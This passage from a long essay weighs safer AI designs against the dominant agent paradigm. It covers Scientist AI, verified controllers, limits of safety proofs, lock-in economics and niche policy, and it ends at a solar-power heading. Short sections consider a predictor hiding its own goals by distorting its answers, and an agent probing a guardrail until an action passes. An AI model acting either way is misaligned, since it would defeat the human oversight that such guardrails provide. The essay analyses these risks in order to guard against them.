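A full test would be expensive because it requires pretraining from scratch. The Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Retraining an existing model on labelled data would be cheaper and could provide early evidence. The performance penalty of Scientist AI will remain unknown until someone runs such experiments at a reasonable scale.

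### A proof about a tank

Scientist AI would attach a probability to each harm. Guaranteed safe AI, an approach researchers defined in 2024, aims for something closer to proof. It uses a world model to describe mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification to define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that the system meets the specification within the world model. Anyone can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

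Take a controller that fills a water tank. Once a minute it reads the level $h_t$, in centimetres, and sets the valve to open ($u_t = 1$) or closed ($u_t = 0$). The world model is that an open valve raises the level by at most 4 cm a minute and a closed valve doesn't raise it at all:

$$h_{t+1} \leq h_t + 4u_t$$

The specification is that the tank's level, $h_t$, never exceeds 100 cm, and the controller opens the valve only when $h_t \leq 96$. The proof goes one minute at a time. If the level is at most 96, it can't pass 100 in the next minute. If it is above 96 but at most 100, the valve is closed and the level doesn't rise. So if the level starts at or below 100 cm, it never exceeds 100 cm.

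Suppose the sensor reads 2 cm too low. At a true level of 98 cm it shows 96, the controller opens the valve, and the water can reach 102 cm. The proof is still valid, but it assumes an accurate sensor. An engineer who knew about the error could add it to the world model and lower the threshold to 94, which would leave the tank slightly emptier. No threshold can compensate for a worn valve that lets in 1 cm a minute even when closed. With nothing draining the tank, it will eventually overflow whatever the controller does, so the engineer has to add a drain or replace the valve.

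A more sophisticated controller could use a neural network to decide when to fill the tank, perhaps to save electricity, while a small verified program overrides it whenever the level is above 96. The proof then covers the small program and doesn't depend on how the network works. This design keeps much of the network's usefulness, but it protects only against harms that a simple rule can prevent.

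### Cheaper proofs

For decades, proofs of this kind took too much labor for most software. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. AI has quickly reduced the labor required, partly because proofs suit reinforcement learning. A proof assistant such as Lean automatically and reliably checks every step of each attempt, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

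In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalised the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, in about 25,000 lines of Lean. Fourteen months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of only 76,000 lines followed within a week, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version shows that line counts are a poor measure of difficulty. But the line counts also show that a proof's length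 is no longer much of an obstacle, because people only have to read the statement of the theorem and trust the checker.

For safety, most of the remaining work is then in writing the statement to be proved. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. But the statement about the tank includes a model of the world, and if that model assumes the tank has no leaks, an AI system can prove the theorem just as easily when the real tank leaks.

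Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with software, where the program is itself a mathematical object and the world model is mainly a description of the processor. A cryptographic library or a program that reads untrusted files is a good candidate. Large neural networks are much harder to verify, because nobody designed their parameters according to a plan that a proof could follow. The practical route is to have a general model write ordinary code and a proof that the code meets its specification. The dominant approach is thus making one of its possible substitutes easier to build, although a general model still writes the code and the proof.

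### Could someone turn the Predictor into an agent?

Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could write a program that repeatedly asks the Predictor which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a goal, then carries out that action. They reply that the agency would then be in code that people can inspect, behind a guardrail. That protects against goals nobody chose, but it doesn't stop a user from deleting the guardrail.

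They also argue that a good Predictor would retain enough information to recover ordinary next-word prediction, since one can ask it what a person would have written next. They mean this as reassurance that the design loses no capability, but it also implies that anyone with a copy of the Predictor could use it as something like a conventional language model. The Predictor would therefore need strict control over who holds copies, as the most capable conventional models do.

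### Could goals arise anyway?

A network that learns only to predict might still develop an internal process with aims of its own, perhaps because that is an efficient way to predict people who have aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could steer events only by distorting the network's answers, and that distortions increase the training loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

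They formalise the absence of preferences as a symmetry, and illustrate it with a point moving along a line, where published predictions influence whether it goes left or right. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the point towards a chosen spot on the right, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards the mirror-image spot on the left. It could still hold the point at the centre, which is its own mirror image. The plan requires this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained network will always make some asymmetric errors. They concede that the requirement is hard to test from outside, and that the Explainer might miss beliefs the network can't put into words.

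### Writing down what counts as harm

A requirement like "the chatbot doesn't damage anyone's mental health" is harder to formalise than "the level stays below 100 cm". In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the problem to drafting laws without loopholes, and said it appeared impossible to define wrong behaviour formally without listing every case.

The 2026 design partly avoids this problem by letting people describe $H$ in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings, and a dangerous reading will make the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the description needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it and training never optimises against it. This is a good argument for a Predictor that works alone, but it is weaker when the guardrail supervises a powerful agent. An agent that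 keeps proposing actions until one passes is searching for gaps in the description, whether or not anyone intended that. The same problem is harder for guaranteed safe AI, because its specifications have to be mathematical.

### The limits of any general checker

Some limits on verification are mathematical, and making proofs easier to produce can't remove them. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program, so no procedure can decide the safety of every agent.

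Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes the question decidable in principle but hardly easier in practice. Suppose an agent's memory holds 100 entries, each of them 0 or 1. A checker that can only observe the agent's behaviour may have to examine more than $10^{30}$ situations before it can rule out a dangerous one. Even if the checker can read the agent's full description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly.

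None of this applies to the tank, because its designer chose a controller simple enough to prove safe and never had to judge an arbitrary agent. Franco and Gershenson agree that safe agents are possible and that someone could in principle prove a particular one safe. They show that any certification method that is never wrong must fail to certify some safe agents. A regulator could still approve only designs that come with a proof, but this would exclude some harmless and perhaps more capable systems, adding to the performance penalty.

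Certified systems can also become unsafe when combined. Franco and Gershenson construct pairs of agents that are each safe alone but dangerous together, because one of them acts only when the other sends a particular message. The same problem can arise with the tank. If a second tank with its own verified controller drains into the first, the first can overflow even though both proofs are correct, because the first tank's world model included only one source of water. An engineer can prove the joint system safe, but only from a world model that includes both tanks and the pipe between them.

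## Why does one approach to AI keep its lead?

A technology can keep its lead because it is better than its rivals, or because so many people have already adopted and improved it. Temporary government support might let a safer design catch up if it is behind only because fewer people have worked on it and used it, but if it is worse at the job, users will probably drop it when the support ends.

### How a small lead can become permanent

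The standard model of a self-reinforcing lead comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which became a journal article in 1989. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a single lasting choice between technologies A and B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Every earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable, for instance because its makers learn from experience, and economists call this increasing returns. Suppose each earlier adopter adds 1, and write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the number of adopters so far:

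| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| User who leans towards A | $10 + n_A$ | $8 + n_B$ |
| User who leans towards B | $8 + n_A$ | $10 + n_B$ |

Once A leads by more than 2 adopters, even users who lean towards B get more from A. Every new user then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens for B if it gets more than 2 ahead.

Until then, each new user is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. (At a lead of exactly 2, some users are indifferent, and we assume they stay with their favourite.) From a level start, it takes nine adopters on average for one technology to get 3 ahead, and the two are equally likely to get there first. If the first user prefers A, A's chance of winning rises to two in three, and if the second does too, it rises to five in six. Someone who knew everything about the technologies and the users' tastes, but not the order in which users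 arrived, could not predict the winner.

A and B are equally good in this example, but a market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose everyone values A at 10 plus 1 per earlier adopter, and B at 8 plus 2 per earlier adopter. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after, because each adoption raises A's value while B's stays at 8. After ten adopters, A is worth 20 to the next user, whereas B would be worth 28 if the same ten had chosen it.

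In the first example, a government that prefers B can put it ahead cheaply by acting at the start. Even if the first three users all lean towards A, the government can persuade them to choose B with payments of just over 2, just over 1 and almost nothing. B then leads by 3 and needs no more help. Once A leads by 100, a subsidy of 50 changes nobody's choice, because users who lean towards B need 98 and the others need more than 102. The required payment falls as B catches up, but the government would spend about 5,000 in total before B could win without help.

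Arthur concluded that timing is all-important, and that a subsidy after lock-in fails unless it is large enough to drive out the incumbent. He also pointed out that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to know, and that exploring many alternatives is expensive. But a government knows least about the alternatives at the start, when it could support one cheaply.

The model leaves out a good deal. Both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. The model assumes that users can't wait or change their minds, but many customers can switch from one AI model to another quite easily. Developers and their suppliers make most of the longer commitments in AI.

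### What the dominant approach has accumulated

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. For decades, this lottery worked against neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be very good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

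The dominant approach now benefits from the same mechanism. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and a chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could marginalise other designs, such as models that generate text by diffusion. The weight-sparse models described earlier may also be at a disadvantage. Chips in 2020 could not exploit zeros scattered irregularly through a network, although Hooker expected later chips to improve.

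Software adds to the advantage. *KernelBench* (2025) recounts that when NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, moved from its A100 chip to the H100, a widely used program for running transformers made 47 per cent less effective use of the hardware, and engineers wrote a different algorithm for the new chip. A design with few users may have nobody to do this work. NVIDIA's own software is so dominant that *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) calls it a single point of failure for the world's computing infrastructure. However, AI may be lowering the software barrier. The models that *KernelBench* tested rarely wrote code tuned to a particular chip, but AI has become much better at programming since.

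People learn the skills that are in demand. In Google DeepMind's plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) report 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera in 2023. Researchers are moving into AI too. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) traced 918,862 moves between the subfields of computer science and found that 54 per cent ended in AI. Those who moved were typically in mid-career and moderately well established.

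The dominant approach can also learn from text as people wrote it, while its rivals often need something extra. Guide Labs had to add concept labels for its interpretable model, and Scientist AI would need labelled records too. The usual benchmarks measure general ability, but not whether a model is readable or has no goals. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which models that train efficiently on existing chips attract more benchmarks, better tools and more investment. This loop can make a design look inevitable when it succeeded partly because it was convenient, though that doesn't show that the alternatives were better.

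Capital may be the largest advantage. According to Shah and colleagues, the cost of training the most advanced models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2024, and developers have to commit this money well in advance. Investors' expectations can also strengthen the lead. Arthur suggested that where people choose according to what they think others will choose, a belief about which option will win can make itself come true, even if it has little basis. An investor who expects transformers to last will pay for chips and data centres that suit them, which makes transformers more likely to last.

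### Is AI research narrowing?

If these advantages are crowding out alternatives, research should be getting less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on AI papers from a large preprint archive, up to August 2020. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into topics, and the researchers then measured diversity in several ways. One measure, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the share of each topic, $p_i$, with the distance between topics, $d_{ij}$, which is greater for topics that rarely appear in the same paper:

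$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

If two topics are at a distance of 1, an even split between them gives $D = 0.5$, and a 90-to-10 split gives 0.18.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017 more than it fell. Research involving companies was less varied than the rest on every measure. It focused more on deep learning, the hardware for it, and applications such as advertising, and less on older AI methods, health and ethics. But the organisations with the narrowest research included Stanford, MIT and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so moving research from companies to leading universities wouldn't necessarily broaden it.

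Newer studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords, with 0 meaning perfectly even. The figure was flat until 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, though slightly more slowly after 2021, while mathematics and physics hardly changed. The researchers attribute the growing similarity in computer science to a concentration of work in areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

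Both results concern computer science as a whole, which could become more uniform by turning towards AI even if AI research itself remained varied. *Paper Espresso* (2026) concludes that AI research is broadening. In its data, up to 408 new topics appeared in a month, and language models accounted for only 13.6 per cent of papers. The entropy of the distribution of papers across topics stayed at about 7.9 bits, the same as if papers were divided equally among some 240 topics.

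A count of topics can miss a convergence of designs, though. *Paper Espresso* also reports that researchers working on diffusion models, which generate images among other things, moved from an older type of network to transformers. That shift makes the technology more uniform without changing the number of topics. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found fewer papers on classical statistical inference in 2022–2024 than in the three years before, but papers on training deep networks also declined. A better measure for policy would be the share of effort going into each basic design. The nearest figure so far comes from Delaney and colleagues, who found that safe-by-design papers made up a tiny share of leading companies' safety research.

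Lu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would come from. They acknowledge that they have only a few years of evidence for the drop in active ideas after the most recent breakthrough, large language models. Their argument for protecting minority approaches is more convincing, since neural networks were a minority approach for decades and nobody can reliably predict the next breakthrough.

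### Google DeepMind's case for continuation

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue to lead for the foreseeable future, and they examine the period to 2030 in detail. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, because progress might stall or another paradigm might take over.

Some researchers think progress is unlikely to stall because most past gains came from more computation, more data and better algorithms. They argue that all three trends could plausibly continue at their historical rates, which should bring further gains. Progress since they wrote has supported their view.

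They argue that another paradigm is unlikely to take over because the current one has a large head start in expertise and capital, and they know of no rival close to matching it. They add that its continued success weakens the incentive to fund alternatives. An unproven paradigm is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and switching could leave developers with data centres and staff suited to the wrong technology. This weaker incentive is the most troubling part of the argument for a policy of replacing the dominant approach, because the funding gap would widen as that approach improved.

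Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if the cost of training keeps growing exponentially, investors will have more reason to look for a cheaper approach. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

But their definition of the paradigm is very broad. It covers systems that learn and search using large amounts of computation and data, along with more efficient algorithms for doing so. The alternatives they name are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. Scientist AI, which would train a large neural network on a great deal of data, probably falls inside the definition. Their forecast could therefore prove right even if a safer design replaced today's agents. A design that can use the same chips and skills would also have less of a head start to overcome.

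### The dominant design may simply be better

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt many of the famous stories of lock-in, including the best known, about the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient", citing a report that the Dvorak layout was 35 per cent faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that August Dvorak, the layout's inventor, had apparently run the most favourable trial himself, and that a US government test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. They later argued that lock-in is a market failure only if people could have known at the time that another choice was better and could feasibly have made it.

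By that standard, the lead of the dominant approach is a failure only if someone can identify a rival that would have done better. AI's history offers evidence for both sides. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and suited the programming languages of the time. Neural networks eventually overtook it, so a better paradigm can displace an entrenched one. But the change took decades and depended on chips made for another purpose.

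Even if the dominant design is the best one for its users, there could be a case for replacing it, because some of its risks fall on other people. If lock-in is all that keeps the dominant design ahead, a government can stop funding a safer rival once it has caught up. But a rival that remains less capable needs permanent support, or a lasting rule or charge that makes buyers take the risks into account.

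Several kinds of evidence could help to tell the two explanations apart:

- **How the gap responds to effort.** Lock-in predicts that a neglected design will improve quickly once people invest in it. If its performance penalty stays large as money, data and engineering increase, the design itself is probably the problem.
- **How it performs on other hardware.** A design that needs no more arithmetic than a transformer but runs slowly on GPUs is a victim of the chips. One that needs far more arithmetic would be expensive on any chip.
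- **What newcomers choose.** If teams with no old equipment or code to protect still choose the dominant approach, that favours its quality, although they also face a labour market and software built around it.

The most direct way to test whether another approach would be more effective is to invest equally in it. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) argues that this is the only way to know, because researchers who try another approach have less infrastructure, less intuition about what works and a smaller community. Nobody is likely to pay for a full test at the scale of the leading models, but some smaller comparisons already exist. For example, the low cost of Guide Labs' concept layer suggests that lack of use is holding that feature back more than any inherent weakness is.

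### Is the path already fixed?

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, takes a much stronger position than DeepMind. Its blog post *The future of AI is already written* claims that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" to a first approximation, by physical constraints and economic incentives. Its evidence is that separate societies keep arriving at the same inventions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and the number zero. Mechanize concludes that agents able to replace workers entirely will arrive whatever anyone decides, because they will be far more useful than tools that assist people.

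In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares this view to the doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but put it only on toys, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. So societies don't always use the technologies they could. Drago also argues that Mechanize's claim is impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any technology people held back wasn't decisive enough to count. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate, as Mechanize is recruiting engineers to build automation and Drago co-founded a company that builds AI meant to keep people in work.

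The historical examples show that technologies don't always arrive in the same order. But they don't show that people will choose a less capable technology when a competitor uses the better one, and Mechanize's argument is strongest on this point. Mechanize argues that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, while many states acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them because there was no comparable alternative.

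But Mechanize concedes that people can easily constrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Drago wants to create such substitutes, including very capable narrow systems, and cites renewable energy as a precedent. They disagree about whether a substitute for general-purpose agents can come close enough in performance and cost, which history alone can't settle. In Arthur's model, early choices can steer a technology even if later ones can't.

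### Private money for other approaches

Investors still fund alternatives. SPRIND (2026), Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, lists three very large early funding rounds for young European AI companies in 2026. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence in London $1.1 billion, and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, $650 million. Lock-in is therefore incomplete, at least for capital, because a laboratory with an unconventional plan can raise enough to hire good researchers and run serious experiments.

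These sums are still small compared with the cost of competing at the largest scale. Kembery (2024) noted in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that a single model trained with ten times the computation of GPT-4 might cost billions of dollars. The new laboratories also have to hire from the same labour market as established ones and, unless they develop their own chips, buy hardware designed for the dominant approach. If one of them still overtakes the leading models, the dominant approach's head start was weaker than it appeared.

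Unconventional designs are not necessarily safer. Recursive Superintelligence's name, for example, suggests that it is not trying to build a narrow system. Private investors want a return, so they will usually fund a safer design only if it also promises to be cheaper or more capable.

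## How is a protected niche supposed to work?

A safer design that performs worse than today's agents will attract few customers or private investors, so it will get little of the use and money that might improve it. Strategic niche management is a method meant to solve this problem. Kemp, Schot and Hoogma (1998) developed it in *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* for fields such as transport and agriculture, where people had ideas for cleaner technologies but few products that satisfied users on performance and price.

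They defined the method as the "creation, development and controlled phase-out of protected spaces" in which people experiment with a promising technology, both to learn whether it is desirable and to help it develop and spread faster.

Experiments should test whether a technology is desirable, even if its promoters already believe in it, because its benefits depend on how people use it. A clean city car does little good if its owners used to take the bus, and a non-agentic predictor may not stay safe if users turn it into an agent. The people running an experiment should therefore be able to conclude that the technology isn't worth supporting.

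Protection needs a phase-out because it can last too long. Schot and Geels (2008), in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, warn that a technology with too little exposure to ordinary competition may become a white elephant. But if protection ends too early, the technology may fail before it can improve. A controlled phase-out reduces protection in steps, for instance by cutting a subsidy each year.

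### Shielding

In 2012 Adrian Smith and Rob Raven divided protection into three functions: shielding, nurturing and empowering. Suppose a health ministry wants hospitals to use readable models, such as the additive model for pneumonia, to decide which patients to admit.

Shielding keeps away some of the pressures that normally determine which technologies survive, including price, technical standards, existing equipment and buyers' habits. Some shields already exist, such as a remote area that the usual infrastructure doesn't reach, or a group of customers who accept lower performance in exchange for something else they value. Others have to be created with grants, exemptions or guaranteed purchases. The ministry could pay five hospitals for the staff time needed to check the model's graphs, and excuse them from comparing it with general assistants on tests of general ability. It shouldn't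 excuse them from measuring the model's accuracy on their own patients, because a less accurate model could lead to deaths.

Hommels, Peters and Bijker argued in 2007 that the method protects too much, and that innovations do better if they face risks and opposition from the start. Schot and Geels replied that controlled exposure was always part of the method. They argued that without some protection these technologies would never get started, because customers aren't asking for them and companies aren't trying to sell them. But they agreed that researchers should pay more attention to how protection ends.

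### Nurturing

Nurturing means improving the technology behind the shield, and it involves expectations, learning and networks.

Expectations attract money and people before there are results. They help most when many people share them, when they are specific enough to guide the work, and when evidence from current projects supports them. For example, the expectation that readable AI will make medicine safer is too vague to help a hospital much. The hospital would know what to measure if the expectation were that doctors will find dangerous errors in the model before it reaches patients, with no loss of accuracy.

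Learning should cover users' preferences, maintenance, production, regulation and effects on society as well as the technology itself. Researchers distinguish first-order learning, which collects facts, from second-order learning, which changes the assumptions behind a project. Measuring the model's accuracy and asking doctors whether they like the display would be first-order learning. The hospitals might also discover that busy doctors never look at the graphs, and that the person who needs them is a specialist who audits the model once a month. That would be second-order learning, because it would change the project's assumption about who the product is for.

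A network should be broad, with different kinds of members, including relative outsiders who question what the others take for granted. It should also be deep, meaning that its members can commit their own organisations. The ministry would want nurses, patients' groups and the supplier of the hospitals' record software, as well as the model's developers and a few enthusiastic doctors.

The evidence for these ideas comes mostly from case studies in Europe. *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition to a Sustainable Transportation* (Schot, Kemp and colleagues, 1999) describes a project to examine 12 transport initiatives. Reviewing this and later research, Schot and Geels report that many demonstration projects had narrow networks and concentrated on first-order learning. Networks that included outsiders produced more second-order learning. Some niches failed because they had too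 few outsiders, and others because they had too few established companies and so lacked resources.

However, researchers judged most of these cases after the fact, and none of the projects had used the method as a plan. The studies suggest that good learning and good results go together, but they don't show that an official can get good results by organising better learning.

Schot and colleagues also classified experiments by how much they allow to change, and gave the most likely result of each kind:

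| | People use the technology in the usual way | People develop new ways of using it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the product changes** | It stays in a protected niche | It finds a niche market |
| **The surrounding system changes too** | It becomes part of the existing regime | It becomes part of a new regime |

If the ministry only replaces one risk score with another on the same screen, its trial belongs in the top left. It would move towards the bottom right if doctors began correcting the model themselves and hospitals reorganised their records and training around that work. The classification is a rough guide, because any kind of experiment can in principle lead to any of the four results.

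### From separate trials to common knowledge

Most trials begin for local reasons, with vague ideas about what the technology is for. Their lessons accumulate only if someone compares them. In a model by Geels and Raven (2006), which Schot and Geels summarise, this comparison gradually produces more specific and stable rules, which guide the next round.

In the hospital example, researchers in one trial might discover the misleading link between asthma and survival, and those in another might find a similar link for patients with a history of chest pain. Together, these findings suggest a general rule that when an illness seems to lower the risk of death, hospitals should check whether patients with that illness receive extra treatment. A third hospital can apply the rule to an illness that neither trial studied. Even a trial that ends badly can contribute to the rule.

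Professional societies and trade associations often compare projects, and sometimes a company does. Shell took part in most Dutch solar projects in the late 1990s and carried lessons from one to the next. But projects also compete with one another, and their managers may prefer to keep what they learn secret. A ministry could require the projects it funds to publish what they learn. It would also have to decide how many designs to support. Supporting more designs gives people more to compare, but it leaves less money for each and delays agreement on a standard.

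A technology can then move from one niche to another, improving and adapting each time, until it can compete in the mainstream. Researchers call this niche branching. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal argued in 1998 that a technology may hardly change when it enters a new niche. It then develops differently because its new users have different demands. A readable pneumonia model might move to predicting readmissions, and later to assessing insurance claims. The most important step is from a technological niche, where the product depends on protection to survive, to a market niche, where some customers choose it because it suits them. This step is also risky for a safer design, because new customers may not care about the property that made it safer. An insurer, for example, might want a model with hundreds of inputs that nobody outside the company can inspect.

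### Empowering: fit in, or change the rules

Empowering prepares a technology to survive without protection. Smith and Raven describe two ways to do this. In fit-and-conform, supporters make the technology competitive under existing market rules, while in stretch-and-transform, they try to change those rules.

A fit-and-conform strategy for the medical model would concentrate on accuracy, price and easy installation. This strategy is plausible because the readable model was about as accurate as its opaque rivals. Hospitals could buy the model through their normal procedures, and few people would have reason to object. But buyers who care only about accuracy would drop it as soon as an opaque rival did slightly better. Even equal accuracy may not be enough, as the case of COMPAS suggests.

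A stretch-and-transform strategy would change what hospitals have to buy. Regulators could refuse to approve a model for admission decisions unless a doctor can trace how it reached a prediction. Insurers could pay for the time doctors spend checking models, and the standard tests could measure readability as well as accuracy. This is much harder politically, because companies that sell opaque models would resist, and so would doctors who thought the rule deprived them of a better tool. Smith and Raven point out that some participants in such disputes have far more influence than others, although no industry lobby or ministry can settle the matter alone.

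The ministry's grants stop under both strategies. Under fit-and-conform, the model then has to compete without them, while stretch-and-transform leaves new rules in place that apply to every supplier. Fit-and-conform is cheaper and less contentious, so it makes sense where practice and investment can remove the performance penalty, but stretch-and-transform is needed where the penalty is permanent.

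### The founders' second thoughts

In 1999, Schot and colleagues thought strategic niche management might be "one of few practicable ways to transform regimes". But the experiments they studied had negligible environmental effects because they were so small, and the link from a single experiment to a whole regime was indirect and uncertain.

Three years later Hoogma and colleagues, including two of the method's other founders, wrote that they had been "certainly over-optimistic" about it. They had expected early use to improve a technology, which would attract more use and more investment. This feedback was "far weaker than expected" and seemed to take five years or more. The experiments, some with electric cars, remained relatively isolated and did not persuade companies to change their strategies or invest heavily in the technologies.

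By 2008 Schot and Geels were describing the method as a useful addition to regulation and market incentives. They had concluded that a niche can rarely transform a regime without outside help, such as a change in oil prices or policies that weaken the regime.

A niche technology can also spread without replacing anything. Dutch power companies adopted biomass by burning it with coal. Schot and Geels don't regard this as a failure, because further learning and stricter rules later led to larger changes in the electricity system. But this outcome is more worrying for someone who wants to replace the dominant approach to AI. Adding a readable concept layer to a general-purpose agent may make it safer, but people will still be using a general-purpose agent.

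### The Dutch energy transition

Political critics of the field ask who decides which technologies deserve protection. The Dutch energy transition programme is a good case for examining this question. It grew out of transition management, a closely related method that places more emphasis on first agreeing a long-term vision. The government adopted the method in its 2001 environmental plan, aiming to restructure whole systems of production and consumption within a generation.

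*The transitions discourse in the ecological modernisation of the Netherlands* (Smith and Kern, 2007) studied the programme through documents and 27 interviews. The economics ministry set up six "platforms" to propose experiments in different areas of energy. It turned to its established contacts, appointed a business representative to chair each platform, and let the chairs find the other members. Only one environmental group took an active part. The chief executive of Shell Netherlands chaired the 17-person taskforce that oversaw the platforms, and other large energy companies were well represented on it.

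The ministry then chose among the proposed experiments by conventional criteria, including costs and benefits, demand, likely business investment and the chance of success. A niche is supposed to shield new technologies from much the same pressures. These criteria favour technologies that are already close to the market and leave little room for an experiment that would be useful mainly for what people learned from its failure. Smith and Kern also found no new regulations or market incentives designed to push the existing energy companies towards a transition. A researcher who had helped to develop the approach complained that people from the existing energy regime were trying to control the process.

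In a second article, *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?*, Kern and Smith (2008) acknowledged considerable achievements but warned that the programme "risks capture by the incumbent energy regime". Renewable energy remained scarce. *Discursive regime dynamics in the Dutch energy transition* (Bosman, Loorbach and colleagues, 2014) reports that its share of Dutch energy consumption rose from 2.6 per cent in 2006 to 3.8 per cent in 2010, while the European Union's average rose from 9.0 to 12.4 per cent. This is weak evidence against the programme, which was only one part of Dutch energy policy, and the Dutch share grew slightly faster in proportion to where it started. Elektor's *Energy is too important to be left to politics* reports that a later coalition government dropped the transition policy and made energy one of nine "top sectors" for economic support. By then, investors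 had lost patience with the repeated changes of course.

The ministry had reason to involve large companies, which had the money, skills and equipment to build things. Schot and Geels present this as a dilemma, because outsiders have newer ideas but fewer resources. *Explorative Transition Governance* (2026), a chapter in Wesche and Hendriks's textbook, lists proactive incumbents among the forces that can speed up a transition, but also describes companies that capture an innovation or use it to improve the existing system. A programme for safer AI would face the same dilemma, because the leading developers have most of the computing power and many of the best engineers. If they chaired the committees that chose the projects, the least risky choice for their business would be to pick designs that improve their current products.

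### Pilots that lead only to more pilots

Schot and colleagues noted in 1999 that many demonstration projects end when the funding stops. Others lead only to more pilots. Later researchers of urban experiments call part of the problem "projectification". Funders want fixed goals, a deadline and measurable results, so managers promise what they can safely deliver. A team that discovers halfway through that it has been asking the wrong question has learned something valuable, but it has still missed its targets.

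An official therefore can't rely on a list of completed projects to tell whether a niche is learning. The field's findings suggest better signs:

| What to look at | The niche is learning | The niche only survives on support |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People revise them in response to results | Every grant application repeats the same promise |
| Assumptions | Some trials have changed the design, the intended user or the purpose | Trials only confirm that users like the product |
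| Network | New kinds of participants join and commit their own resources | The same grant recipients return each time |
| Lessons | New trials build on published findings from earlier ones | Each trial starts from scratch |
| Protection | Support per user falls and people keep using the product | Use stops when the money does |

These signs are more useful together. A company may invest its own money to keep control of a rival technology, as the Dutch case suggests, and a well-written report may describe lessons that nobody applied. Falling support is the hardest sign to fake, but it comes late. The feedbacks can take more than five years, so an official who demands falling support after two may close a niche that is working. In the early years, it makes more sense to ask what the participants have changed their minds about.

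For a safer AI design, the official should also check whether independent testers have seriously tried to show that it is unsafe, and whether funding would stop if they succeeded. The ministry should set this condition for ending funding before it awards the first grant, when nobody's job depends on the test results yet.

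## Did public policy make solar and wind power cheap?

Solar power is the usual example of a technology that grew from niches into the mainstream with public help. When solar cells first went on sale in 1957, their electricity cost about $300,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), according to Bistline's review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) estimate for the International Renewable Energy Agency that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of $44 per MWh in 2025. Governments spent heavily in between, but costs might have fallen without that spending.

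### From satellites to rooftops

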